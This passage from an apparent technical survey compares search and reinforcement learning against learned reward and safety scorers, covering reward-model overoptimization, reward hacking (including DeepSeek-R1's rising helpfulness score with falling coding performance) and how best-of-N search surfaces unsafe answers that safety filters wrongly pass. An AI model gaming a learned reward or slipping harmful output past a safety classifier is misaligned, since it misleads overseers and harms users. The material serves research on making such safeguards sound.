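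An agent that cannot undo its actions depends on the critic's judgement before it acts. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests that judgement on 984 decisions, each offering a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Four process reward models built for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53%, where guessing would score about 50%, so what they had learned did not carry over. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude 4.5 Haiku from 2025, scored 75.1%.

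Li and colleagues also trained three scorers, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, on data from two of the benchmark's four environments. Before this training, the Qwen model averaged 64.9% in the other two environments. Training on labelled examples lowered that average to 51.6%, or to 56.0% when the examples included written reasoning, while reinforcement learning raised it to 79.0%. Specialised training can therefore make a critic worse once the agent moves to unfamiliar tools. When Li and colleagues used various models to choose among eight attempts at a task, the models that scored below 50% on the benchmark often made the agent less successful.

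The direction of the errors also matters, because wrongly approving an irreversible step is usually worse than wrongly rejecting it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compares 20 language models' judgements of individual steps with human labels, and reports that the models may lean towards calling steps good and have trouble recognising neutral ones.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) is a search method for web agents that accounts for irreversible actions. Before each action, a rule flags it as potentially destructive if it presses Enter or clicks a button, unless the button's label suggests something harmless such as "search". The agent postpones flagged actions while safer ones remain promising. After an action, the system inspects the network traffic for requests that usually change data on the server. If it finds one, it discards all earlier states and restarts the search from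 the current page. To return to an earlier page, the agent first retraces its steps in a separate browser tab, and it abandons the attempt if the pages no longer match its records.

An agent without tree search succeeded on 54.8% of 155 web tasks. Adding a plain tree search lowered the success rate to 51.6%, a loss of five tasks. Handling destructive actions did not by itself change the overall rate. Better rules for choosing the next action raised it to 58.7%, and the check in a separate tab raised it to 60.0%.

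These success rates measure task completion, not how often exploration changed something the user wanted left alone. Only about 37% of the flagged actions were destructive, and that figure leaves out destructive actions the rule failed to flag. The network check can catch some of those, but only after they take effect.

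## Whether search amplifies errors more than training

Developers can also use a learned score to train a model instead of steering it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats many times, usually with a penalty for moving far from the base model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the best possible outcome is a model that writes each answer with

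probability ∝ base probability × exp(score / β).

Token reweighting approximates this same ideal for whole answers, with λ = 1/β. In principle, search and training can therefore optimize equally hard against the same scorer. In practice, they change the model's outputs by different amounts and in different ways, and whether search amplifies errors more depends on whether the two are compared at equal KL divergence, equal learned score, or equal compute.

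### Distance from the base model

Best-of-N makes an answer at score percentile u exactly N u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 256, this is 5.545 − 0.996, or about 4.5 nats. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. Ties reduce the divergence, to zero if every answer gets the same score, so *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper bound.

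In stepwise search, these distances add up. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given the steps already written. If no scores are tied, choosing the best of eight candidates adds log 8 − 7/8, or 1.2 nats, at each step. After 50 steps, the output distribution is about 60 nats from the base model. Best-of-N would need roughly 4 × 10²⁶ complete answers to go that far. The stepwise search generates only 400 candidate steps, as much text as eight complete answers. Choosing the best of eight complete answers would move the distribution only 1.2 nats.

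Suppose a critic slightly overrates a phrase that the base model uses in half of its steps, and the candidates are otherwise equal. Best-of-256 over whole answers returns an answer with the phrase in about 35 of 50 steps. Best-of-8 at every step returns one with the phrase in nearly all 50, because at least one of the eight candidates almost always contains it, and it generates 1/32 as much text. Stepwise search can exploit a critic's errors far more than best-of-N because it can select overrated features one step at a time, whereas best-of-N needs them to occur together in a single sampled answer.

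KL alone does not measure harm, because the same search would also select the phrase if it were a real merit. Always writing "do not" where the base model is equally likely to write "don't" is harmless, yet it adds 0.69 nats of KL each time, or 35 nats over 50 occurrences. Raising the frequency of a dangerous instruction from 1 in 100,000 answers to 1 in 100 adds only 0.06 nats. For this reason, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) advises against using KL to compare different methods, although it is a useful gauge within a single method.

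### OpenAI's early experiments

Gao and colleagues also made the best-known direct comparison, which dates from before ChatGPT. Collecting human judgements at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against the smaller models, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and graded the results with the gold model.

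In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves were

best-of-N: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d).

Here α reflects the early gains and β the damage from overoptimisation. Each method has its own α and β. This β is unrelated to the penalty above. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested its prediction at N = 60,000, about 10 nats from the base model. The curve for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

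The formulas imply that best-of-N declines faster after its peak than reinforcement learning does. The gain from best-of-N falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence at its peak, compared with about 7.4 (e²) times for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, and its gold score began to fall at a higher KL. Best-of-N always samples from the original model, so its KL grows only with log N. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the model the previous update produced, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. So at equal KL, best-of-N has both optimised and overoptimised further.

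Most of this difference disappeared when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal learned scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between its learned and gold scores, so under light optimisation it needed a higher learned score to match best-of-N's gold score. With more optimisation, it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N did. By this comparison, neither method clearly amplifies errors more than the other.

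Adding a KL penalty raised the learned score achievable at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already reported a similar result with human judges. At the same average learned reward, people rated summaries from best-of-N and PPO about equally, although the PPO models were further from the starting model. The paper doesn't show the data for this comparison. Its two final PPO models were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, and best-of-N would need about 3 million candidates to reach 14 nats. In a separate test, stronger PPO training first improved the summaries and then made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively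 correlated with human preferences.

More recent work still finds that best-of-N uses KL efficiently. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites results in which best-of-N often beats reinforcement learning on the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. But these comparisons concern whole answers. Gao and colleagues list beam search and classifier-based steering among the methods they did not test, so their best-of-N curve can't be assumed to hold for a stepwise search at 60 nats.

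### A comparison by compute

Training takes a lot of compute once, whereas search takes extra compute on every query. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the two for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. One version was trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on an object detector, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. The other was the base model with best-of-16, where a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) picked one of 16 generated images.

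People judged the results on 398 new prompts. The table shows the base model's percentage of correct images with selection minus the trained model's percentage with single images, so negative numbers mean training did better.

| Who picks the base model's image | All prompts | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, from 16 (first check) | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
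| 8-billion-parameter model, from 16 (second check) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter model, from 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

Training did far better than selection on prompts that asked for one object to the left of another, or for a similar arrangement, no matter who picked the images, because the base model rarely drew the right layout. On the other prompts, selection from 16 images or fewer did about as well as training, so the overall result depends on the mix of prompts. The last row is weaker evidence because one person looked through the base images in sequence, which may have favoured the base model.

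Among the images that people called wrong, an automatic judge of the same kind as the picker accepted 34.7% of those selected by best-of-16, but only 18.8% of those from the trained model. Each selected image had outscored 15 others under a similar model, so its faults tended to be ones that such models miss. Training did not show the same weakness with a detector similar to its reward, which accepted 9.4% of the trained model's wrong images and 13.6% of those from search.

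That detector was biased towards training in another way, because it recognised 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of search's. People put search 5.5 points behind training. On the same images, the detector put search 10.8 points behind, and the judge resembling the picker put it 0.5 points ahead. An evaluation that uses a model related to either scorer can therefore reverse the conclusion.

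Best-of-16 used 16.4 times as much compute per prompt as generating a single image with the trained model. Bhatnagar estimates that this saving would offset 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. The trained model also solved some prompts that were impractical to solve by sampling. It solved 20 prompts that the base model failed in 128 attempts, while the base model solved 3 that the trained model failed. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of the 20.

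The main comparison uses different scorers for search and training, so it does not isolate the effect of the method. Bhatnagar also tried the training reward as a picker on the 258 prompts with objects that the reward covers. Best-of-16 was then correct 43.2% of the time, against 54.6% for the trained model and 27.2% for a single base image. Search and training used the same reward here, but the automatic judging rule exaggerates training's 11-point lead. The study did not vary the amount of training and tried at most 32 images with a practical picker, so it cannot show how far either method can go before quality declines. Its results are also not direct evidence about text or about critics that score unfinished work.

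### Search and training need different things from a scorer

Using the same scorer for best-of-N and reinforcement learning can also bias the comparison, because the two methods use its scores differently. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a scorer that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for it. Such a scorer can still work poorly for reinforcement learning, which also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the answers a model is likely to write all receive nearly the same score, the model has almost nothing to learn from.

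Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. The limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores over the model's own answers, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the limit is ten times higher.

The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, again with a high-quality reward model (the "gold" model) in place of people. One scorer kept the gold model's ranking (100% accuracy) but compressed the differences between answers, so its scores had a variance of only 0.11 on a scale common to all the scorers. Training with it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate scorers, which ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with a learned scorer raised the gold reward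 faster than training with the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under learned scorers and sometimes fell.

High variance does not make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the gold reward, because it was inaccurate.

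Value-guided methods also differ from each other in this way. Beam search uses only the order of the critic's estimates, while token reweighting also uses their size. Halving all differences between the estimates leaves beam search's choices unchanged, but has the same effect on reweighting as halving λ. A perfect ranking of finished answers does not guarantee good choices between prefixes, as in the earlier example where beam search failed with exact values.

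Razin and colleagues prove their result for best-of-N, but their experiments cover only training. Neither they nor Bhatnagar compare stepwise search with training on the same critic, the comparison that would settle the question for value-guided decoding.

The closest available evidence comes from separate studies of Qwen process reward models. Tiwari and colleagues found that training on such a model's scores alone drove accuracy to zero, while Cinquin and colleagues found that beam search with one stayed close to the accuracy of a majority vote. The studies used different base models and problems, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that training can reach outputs that a modest search would seldom find, such as a "solution" that stops after one sentence.

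### Errors that end with the query and errors that stay

Search is at a disadvantage to training because it optimises against the scorer afresh on every prompt, so it can exploit even rare mistakes. A mistake that affects one prompt in 10,000 will hardly influence training, because the updates reinforce whatever earns high scores across many prompts. A search on that prompt can still find the overrated answer and return it. The scorer also stays frozen during the search, although it may be wrong about the answers that selection favours, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes.

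Gao and colleagues' measurements do not clearly support the argument that training should average out the scorer's random errors, leaving only its consistent biases, while search selects for both. In their experiments, reinforcement learning had the larger gap between learned and gold scores at first, which is the opposite of what this argument implies. They attribute the eventual decline in gold scores to optimised answers leaving the reward model's training distribution, which can happen with either method.

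Training, for its part, can refresh its reward model as it goes. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If k successive reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, the predicted gold score is

d (α − β log d + β log k).

Using four reward models in turn multiplies the predicted gold score by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4, at the distance where a single model's gold score would peak. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction. Using several models reduces only the part of the loss described by β, so ordinary noise in the scores remains.

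Stiennon and colleagues did something like this. The training data for their final reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries written by models trained against an earlier version of it. Search can use refreshed critics too, as iterative value refinement showed, but the search itself doesn't correct the critic, so someone has to collect the steered answers and retrain the critic on them.

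The main structural argument for search is that its effect ends with the query. An operator who discovers that a critic overrates some harmful kind of answer can switch off or replace the critic without changing the base model. Training writes the same error into the weights, where it can affect tasks that the reward model never scored. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a case in which a learned helpfulness score kept rising during training on it while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Undoing such damage requires returning to an earlier version of the model or training again.

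The advantage of reversibility disappears if developers later train on the steered answers, because the critic's errors then enter the weights. Reversibility also complicates testing, because someone can raise N, λ or the beam width after a safety evaluation, and its results may no longer apply even though the weights have not changed.

### Searching with the score that trained the model

Many systems will use both training and search, and the risk is greatest when both use the same scorer. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(λ₁ × score) and search multiplies the result by exp(λ₂ × score). Together they multiply the base probability by exp((λ₁ + λ₂) × score), so adding search has the same effect as training harder on the same errors. The KL divergence from the trained model doesn't include how far training had already moved the model from the base model.

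In an invented example, ordinary bad answers score 0, good answers score 1, and a rare kind of worthless answer scores 2. Training multiplies the base probabilities by exp(2 × score) and rescales them.

| Method | Good (%) | Overrated and worthless (%) | Ordinary bad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one answer | 50.0 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| Base model, best of 16 | 98.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Base model, best of 64 | 93.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
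| Trained model, one answer | 87.0 | 1.3 | 11.7 |
| Trained model, best of 16 | 81.3 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| Trained model, best of 64 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 0.0 |

Training and search are each a clear improvement when used alone. But training makes the overrated answers 13 times as common, so a search that was safe on the base model often finds them on the trained model. An N tuned on the base model would be far too high for the trained one.

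Training can also leave search with less varied answers to choose from. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, point out that standard training maximises the average reward, while best-of-N depends on the highest-reward answers. They cite evidence that reward-guided training reduces the diversity that best-of-N relies on. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports the same problem after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, where best-of-N results got worse at large N. Both papers propose training methods that optimise best-of-N performance directly. These methods restore the benefit of search, as measured by the scorer, but they would also train the model to produce the answers that the scorer overrates most.

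One reason to reuse a critic from training, such as PPO's value model, is that it learned from the trained model's own text, so its estimates should be more reliable for that model than an outside critic's. This may partly explain why PPO-MCTS worked as well as it did for Liu, Cohen and colleagues, whose gains held up in human evaluation. But training a critic on the model's own text does not prevent errors in the reward itself.

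Using a different scorer for the search than for training seems safer. In Bhatnagar's study, best-of-16 with a vision-language picker that had played no part in training raised the trained model from 68.0% to 77.8% correct, according to the two automatic judges. A second scorer's protection depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first, and scorers built from similar models or data may make many of the same ones.

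### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards and tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models in training. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, a step's correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the model finds ways to score well without doing what the developers want. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken more compute and complicated the whole process.

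The DeepSeek-R1 paper is more positive about using process reward models in search than in training. It describes them as good at reranking a set of answers and assisting guided search. Its main objection is that their benefit during large-scale training was small compared with the extra compute they required.

For tree search, the developers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, and trained both the model and the critic on the answers that the search found. They limited the number of extensions from each position to keep the tree manageable, but this limit could trap the search in poor solutions. The critic guided every step, so its weaknesses also limited the quality of the data for the next round of training.

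For reasoning tasks, they used rules instead of learned scores, checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running a program against tests. They used learned preference scores for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

This account is only weak evidence that learned scores can cause more trouble in training than in a limited search. It describes one company's experience developing a model released in January 2025 and gives no measurements for the abandoned methods. The developers also say that their failures do not show the methods to be unworkable. *DeepSearch* (2025) has since used tree search in training to improve a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. Its rewards come from final answers that a program can check, so the result does not address DeepSeek's objection to learned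 rewards.

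## Steering with learned safety scores

A system that steers towards safety usually needs a second aim, because the safest answer, such as a refusal or a string of nonsense, is often useless. Developers therefore tend to train two scorers, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model or classifier for harm, and they need a rule to combine the scores. Under some rules, a small error in the safety score slightly shifts the odds of a harmful answer, while under others it has no effect unless it lets a harmful answer through.

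### Putting a price on harm

The simplest rule subtracts one score from the other:

score = reward − p × cost,

where p is the price of harm in units of reward. Developers often set p by hand. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a limit on the average cost. The base model writes several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. For any p, these samples give an estimate of the average cost under the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(score / β) and rescales. The average cost never rises as p rises, so a binary search finds the lowest price that keeps it within the limit.

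Suppose the base model gives a helpful but harmful answer to a dangerous question half the time (reward 1, cost 1) and refuses the other half (reward 0, cost 0), with β = 1. At p = 0, the harmful answer's probability rises to 73%. To bring the average cost down to 0.2, p must be about 2.39.

The limit applies only to the average harm score, so Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet it and still give a few severely harmful answers. The score is also a learned estimate of harm, and the calculation describes the ideal distribution, which best-of-N only approximates. For token-by-token steering, they call the calculated weight on the harm score a heuristic.

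They trained both scorers on BeaverTails, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harm, and steered two models with 3 billion parameters. With best-of-N, penalty weights below the calculated one exceeded the harm limit, and higher weights reduced helpfulness more than necessary. They then compared methods on 1,024 prompts, scoring answers with separate public reward and cost models from the Beaver family. For the Llama model, best-of-N at the calculated weight of 0.6 balanced helpfulness and safety better than any other decoding method. ARGS and two other token-by-token methods produced less helpful answers than the unsteered model. CD-Q did best of these three and was the only one with a critic trained to predict future reward. Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under a similar harm limit, beat all the decoding methods.

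When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, the penalty made almost no difference to best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini fails to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the Beaver judges. That is plausible, but the Beaver judges come from the same research group as the BeaverTails data, so they may share blind spots with the scorers used for steering. Some of the gain measured with them could be agreement between similar models.

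### Giving each answer a budget

With a price, a sufficiently helpful answer can pay for any amount of harm. InferenceGuard, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, gives each answer a fixed budget instead. A cost model scores the text as it grows, and the system updates the remaining budget by the rule

new budget = (old budget − cost) / γ,

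where γ is 0.999 in the experiments and makes later costs count slightly less. Starting from a budget of 10, costs of 4, 3 and 2 leave about 1, and the answer is acceptable. Costs of 4, 3 and 5 overspend the budget, and a large penalty then replaces the answer's reward, however helpful the answer is.

The remaining budget is part of the state, so the critic receives it as an input and can give a risky passage a worse score when little budget is left. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters and uses the base model's internal activations instead of the text, which keeps it comparatively small and fast. One output predicts whether any budget will remain at the end, and another predicts the task score of the finished answer. To train the critic, Ji and colleagues had the base model write five answers to each training prompt and scored them with the cost and reward models.

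At inference, the system runs a beam search over blocks of 32 tokens. With 128 candidates, it keeps the best 32 after each block. An unfinished candidate receives the penalty unless the critic estimates its chance of staying within budget at above 50%, and the system ranks the remaining candidates by predicted reward. If no candidate passes, the system tries once more, excluding the tokens that failed candidates used at the same positions. If the second attempt also fails, it continues with the candidates it has.

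In probability theory, an event happens "almost surely" if its probability is 1. The proof that InferenceGuard's ideal version is almost surely safe uses an infinite penalty for exceeding the safety budget. Any positive chance of exceeding the budget would make a steered model's expected penalty infinite, so a model with a finite expected penalty must stay within budget with probability 1.

This proof assumes that the steered model is the exact optimum and that staying within budget is possible. The working system instead has a finite penalty, a learned critic and a limited number of candidates. The proof also assumes that the activations preserve everything relevant about the text, and that costs are never negative, since otherwise harmless text could offset harmful text that had already exceeded the budget. The cost model in the experiments does produce negative scores, so meeting that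 assumption takes an extra step, such as counting them as zero. The most important limitation is that "safe" means within budget according to the cost model, so the theorem doesn't cover any kind of harm that the cost model misses.

The tests used two base models with 7 billion parameters, Alpaca (without safety training) and Beaver (with it), and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. The table shows results from the 2025 version of the work, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) later published in a journal as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*. "Price" means a fixed p of 5.

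| Method | Alpaca, within budget (%) | Alpaca, average reward | Beaver, within budget (%) | Beaver, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.5 | 6.15 | 75.9 | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200 with a price | 54.2 | 5.25 | 85.8 | 6.61 |
| Best-of-200 with a budget | 60.1 | 7.51 | 97.8 | 9.01 |
| Beam search with a price | 50.2 | 6.58 | 87.4 | 8.63 |
| Beam search with a budget | 58.9 | 8.29 | 97.4 | 10.31 |
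| ARGS with the cost model | 81.6 | 0.19 | 98.4 | 0.01 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.1 | 7.08 | 99.7 | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0 | 6.81 | 100 | 10.27 |

On Alpaca, beam search with a penalty had a lower average harm score than beam search with a budget (−1.02 versus 0.64), but fewer of its answers stayed within the limit. A method that controls the average can achieve a low one even when many individual answers exceed the limit.

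On Alpaca, most of InferenceGuard's advantage seems to come from the second attempt after a failed round. With the same number of candidates, beam search with a budget kept 58.9% of answers within budget, InferenceGuard without the critic kept 88.1%, and adding the critic raised that by another 3 points. Both versions of InferenceGuard took more than a minute per answer, compared with about a second for the unsteered model.

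A good safety score can mean little by itself. When ARGS used the cost model on Beaver, 98.4% of its answers stayed within budget, but the examples in the paper are mostly broken sentences that don't address the question.

The same cost model supplied the critic's training labels, guided the search and determined which answers counted as safe. A safety rate of 100% therefore means that the search always found an answer this model classed as safe. Because search favours answers whose safety the model overestimates, the rate would probably be lower by an independent standard, but the experiments cannot show by how much. They also did not test jailbreaks, which Ji and colleagues name as future work.

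### Filtering tokens by their value

A filter can also work on single tokens. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use a critic whose value estimate is the chance of a safe ending. The algorithm has one main setting, the threshold c:

1. The base model draws K candidates for the next token from its ordinary probabilities.
2. The critic estimates the chance of a safe ending after each candidate.
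3. The first candidate with an estimate of at least c joins the answer.
4. If all K candidates fail, the one with the highest estimate joins the answer.
5. The procedure repeats until the answer ends.

Apart from the fallback in step 4, the filter deletes every token whose value is below the threshold and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the nosebleed example, "back", "over" and "forward" have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 removes "back" and leaves "over" with 75% and "forward" with 25%. The average value rises from 0.36 to 0.60, at a KL divergence of 0.92 nats. Reweighting at λ = 5 achieved 0.72 for almost the same divergence, so the filter is less efficient at a single risky step. The filter's advantage is that it changes nothing when every token passes the threshold, while reweighting still shifts the probabilities towards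 higher estimates. With exact values, the threshold also limits how often the filter disturbs answers that would have been safe.

A prefix's true value is an average of the values of its possible next tokens, so if the prefix has a value of at least c, at least one next token does too. If the values are exact and the prompt starts above this threshold, there is always an acceptable token to choose. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, filtering never lowers the chance of a safe ending.

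That guarantee doesn't hold for estimated values, and the K candidates may not include an acceptable token even if one exists. If the passing tokens have a combined probability of 40%, ten candidates all fail 0.6% of the time, but if the combined probability is 5%, they all fail 60% of the time. The method then falls back to the candidate with the highest estimate, which is best-of-N applied to a single token. So it mostly avoids selecting by highest score, except when the critic rates nearly every token as risky.

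In the experiments, the critic for the filter and every rival method was a small network that takes the base model's activations as input. At similar levels of safety, the filter's answers stayed closer in meaning to the unsteered ones than answers from token reweighting, ARGS or a third method. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as its rivals, and sometimes better.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the critic's training data and also judged the harmlessness and helpfulness of the results. If it labels some kind of harmful answer as safe, the critic learns the error, the filter lets such answers through, and the judge rates them as harmless. The absolute safety rates are therefore less reliable than the comparison between methods, which all used the same critic. The similarity results do not depend on the Llama judge, because a separate model measured them.

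### What an error does to a filter

An error in the critic's estimates enters a reweighted distribution through the exponent. Let η be the largest error among the estimates for the possible next tokens. In the worst case, the critic overrates one group of tokens by η and underrates all the others by η, which multiplies the group's odds by exp(2λη). Einbinder and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the intended and actual distributions is then at most

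tanh(λη / 2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1. With η = 0.1, the limit is 5% at λ = 1, 24% at λ = 5 and 46% at λ = 10. Some distributions reach the limit exactly.

An error affects a filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. Let A be the combined base probability of the tokens that should pass. Let M₊ be the base probability of those less than η above the threshold, and M₋ the base probability of the tokens up to η below it. The worst-case distance is the larger of

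M₊ / A and M₋ / (A − M₊ + M₋).

If no token's true value lies within η of the threshold, both are zero.

In the nosebleed example, a threshold of 0.4 tolerates any error below 0.1, because the nearest value is 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 gives the same output when the values are exact. But if the critic overrates "back" by 0.05, all three tokens pass, and the bad advice gets back its full probability of 60%. The same error can change reweighting at λ = 5 by at most 12%. A filter is therefore more robust than reweighting when values are clearly high or low, and more fragile when they cluster near the threshold.

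Einbinder and colleagues also tested the two methods while adding normally distributed noise to the critic's estimates at each step. The noise had a standard deviation of up to twice the estimates' own variation within an answer. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers without added noise and at the highest noise level.

| Prompts | No steering | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Reweighting, no noise | Reweighting, most noise |
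|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76.0 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86.0 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

Across five noise levels and three datasets, the filter did better in 14 of 15 settings. The exception was BeaverTails at the second-highest noise level, where the filter scored 89.0% against 90.0%. Three of the 15 settings had no added noise. Standard errors were about 2 points, so several of the other differences could be due to chance.

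The result is also weaker evidence of robustness than the count suggests, because the filter was ahead before noise was added. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost 6 points with noise and reweighting lost none. Noise could have little effect on reweighting because reweighting was hardly steering the model. It ran at λ = 0.2, which Einbinder and colleagues chose so that both methods would enforce a similar threshold. At that setting, the formula changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22, and even an error of 1, the largest possible for a probability, could shift the distribution by no more than 10%.

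The noise was also random, so it could overrate a harmful token at one step and underrate it at the next, and the test did not include a search for tokens that the noise overrated. A real critic's errors are more likely to recur whenever particular phrases or ideas appear. The test therefore shows that the filter tolerates imprecise estimates, but not that it still works when a search finds the text that the critic overrates.

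### When a filter's mistakes win the ranking

Value-filtered decoding accepts the first candidate that passes, without comparing it with others. Many systems instead filter complete answers for safety and return the most helpful one that passes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study this combination in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. The base model writes N answers, a safety filter rejects those that score below a threshold, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring remaining answer. If nothing passes, the system returns no answer. Wachi et al. define safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe.

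A filter that wrongly admits a few unsafe answers may do little harm by itself, but ranking the admitted answers by reward can increase the risk. If 2% of the admitted answers are unsafe, a random choice among them returns an unsafe one 2% of the time, no matter how many were admitted. Choosing the highest-ranked answer returns an unsafe one more often if unsafe answers are over-represented at the highest reward scores. That may well happen with harmful requests, because an answer that complies can look more helpful than one that refuses.

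Wachi and colleagues state the condition in terms of the upper tails of the reward scores. Let S(t) be the probability that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and has a reward score above t. Let U(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer. For any t, the chance that the system returns an unsafe answer is at least

(1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − U(t))^N.

The first term is the chance that no safe admitted answer scores above t, and the second is the chance that no admitted answer, safe or unsafe, does. If 1% of all samples are unsafe answers that are admitted and score higher than every safe answer, the bound is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

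Less complete separation between the two groups is enough. If t can be raised as N grows so that the expected number of safe answers above t, N × S(t), goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N × U(t), grows without limit, then the probability of returning an unsafe answer approaches 1.

High average accuracy does not prevent this. Suppose the base model can write only two answers, and writes the unsafe one once in 10,000 tries. The filter scores the unsafe answer just high enough to pass its threshold of 0.95, and the reward model rates it slightly above the safe one. Both scorers are right on 99.99% of samples, and the filter's root-mean-square error is below 0.01. Yet if the system draws about 46,000 samples, it returns the unsafe answer 99% of the time.

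A simulation shows the same effect with less extreme scores. In the simulation, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe answers that pass have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe answers and 1.0 on the unsafe ones. With one sample, 2.3% of the returned answers are unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% are unsafe, and the average true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.20. At that point, roughly 3,200 safe answers and only about 80 unsafe ones pass the filter, but the highest score is about 1.5 among the safe answers and about 2.6 among the unsafe ones. Choosing at random among the answers that pass keeps the unsafe rate near its original level however many samples are drawn.

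### The test with language models

Wachi and colleagues then collected 893 harmful prompts from three public collections of attacks and kept 714 of them for testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, filtered the answers, and a Beaver model ranked those that passed. A different classifier, from the HarmBench project, classified the chosen answers as safe or unsafe. Because this classifier was not used for filtering or ranking, the test is more independent than those of InferenceGuard and value-filtered decoding. The HarmBench classifier is still a learned model that makes errors, and Wachi and colleagues do not treat its results as ground truth.

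The share of returned answers that HarmBench's classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. When a Skywork reward model replaced Beaver, with the same answers and filter decisions, the share fell to 6.8%.

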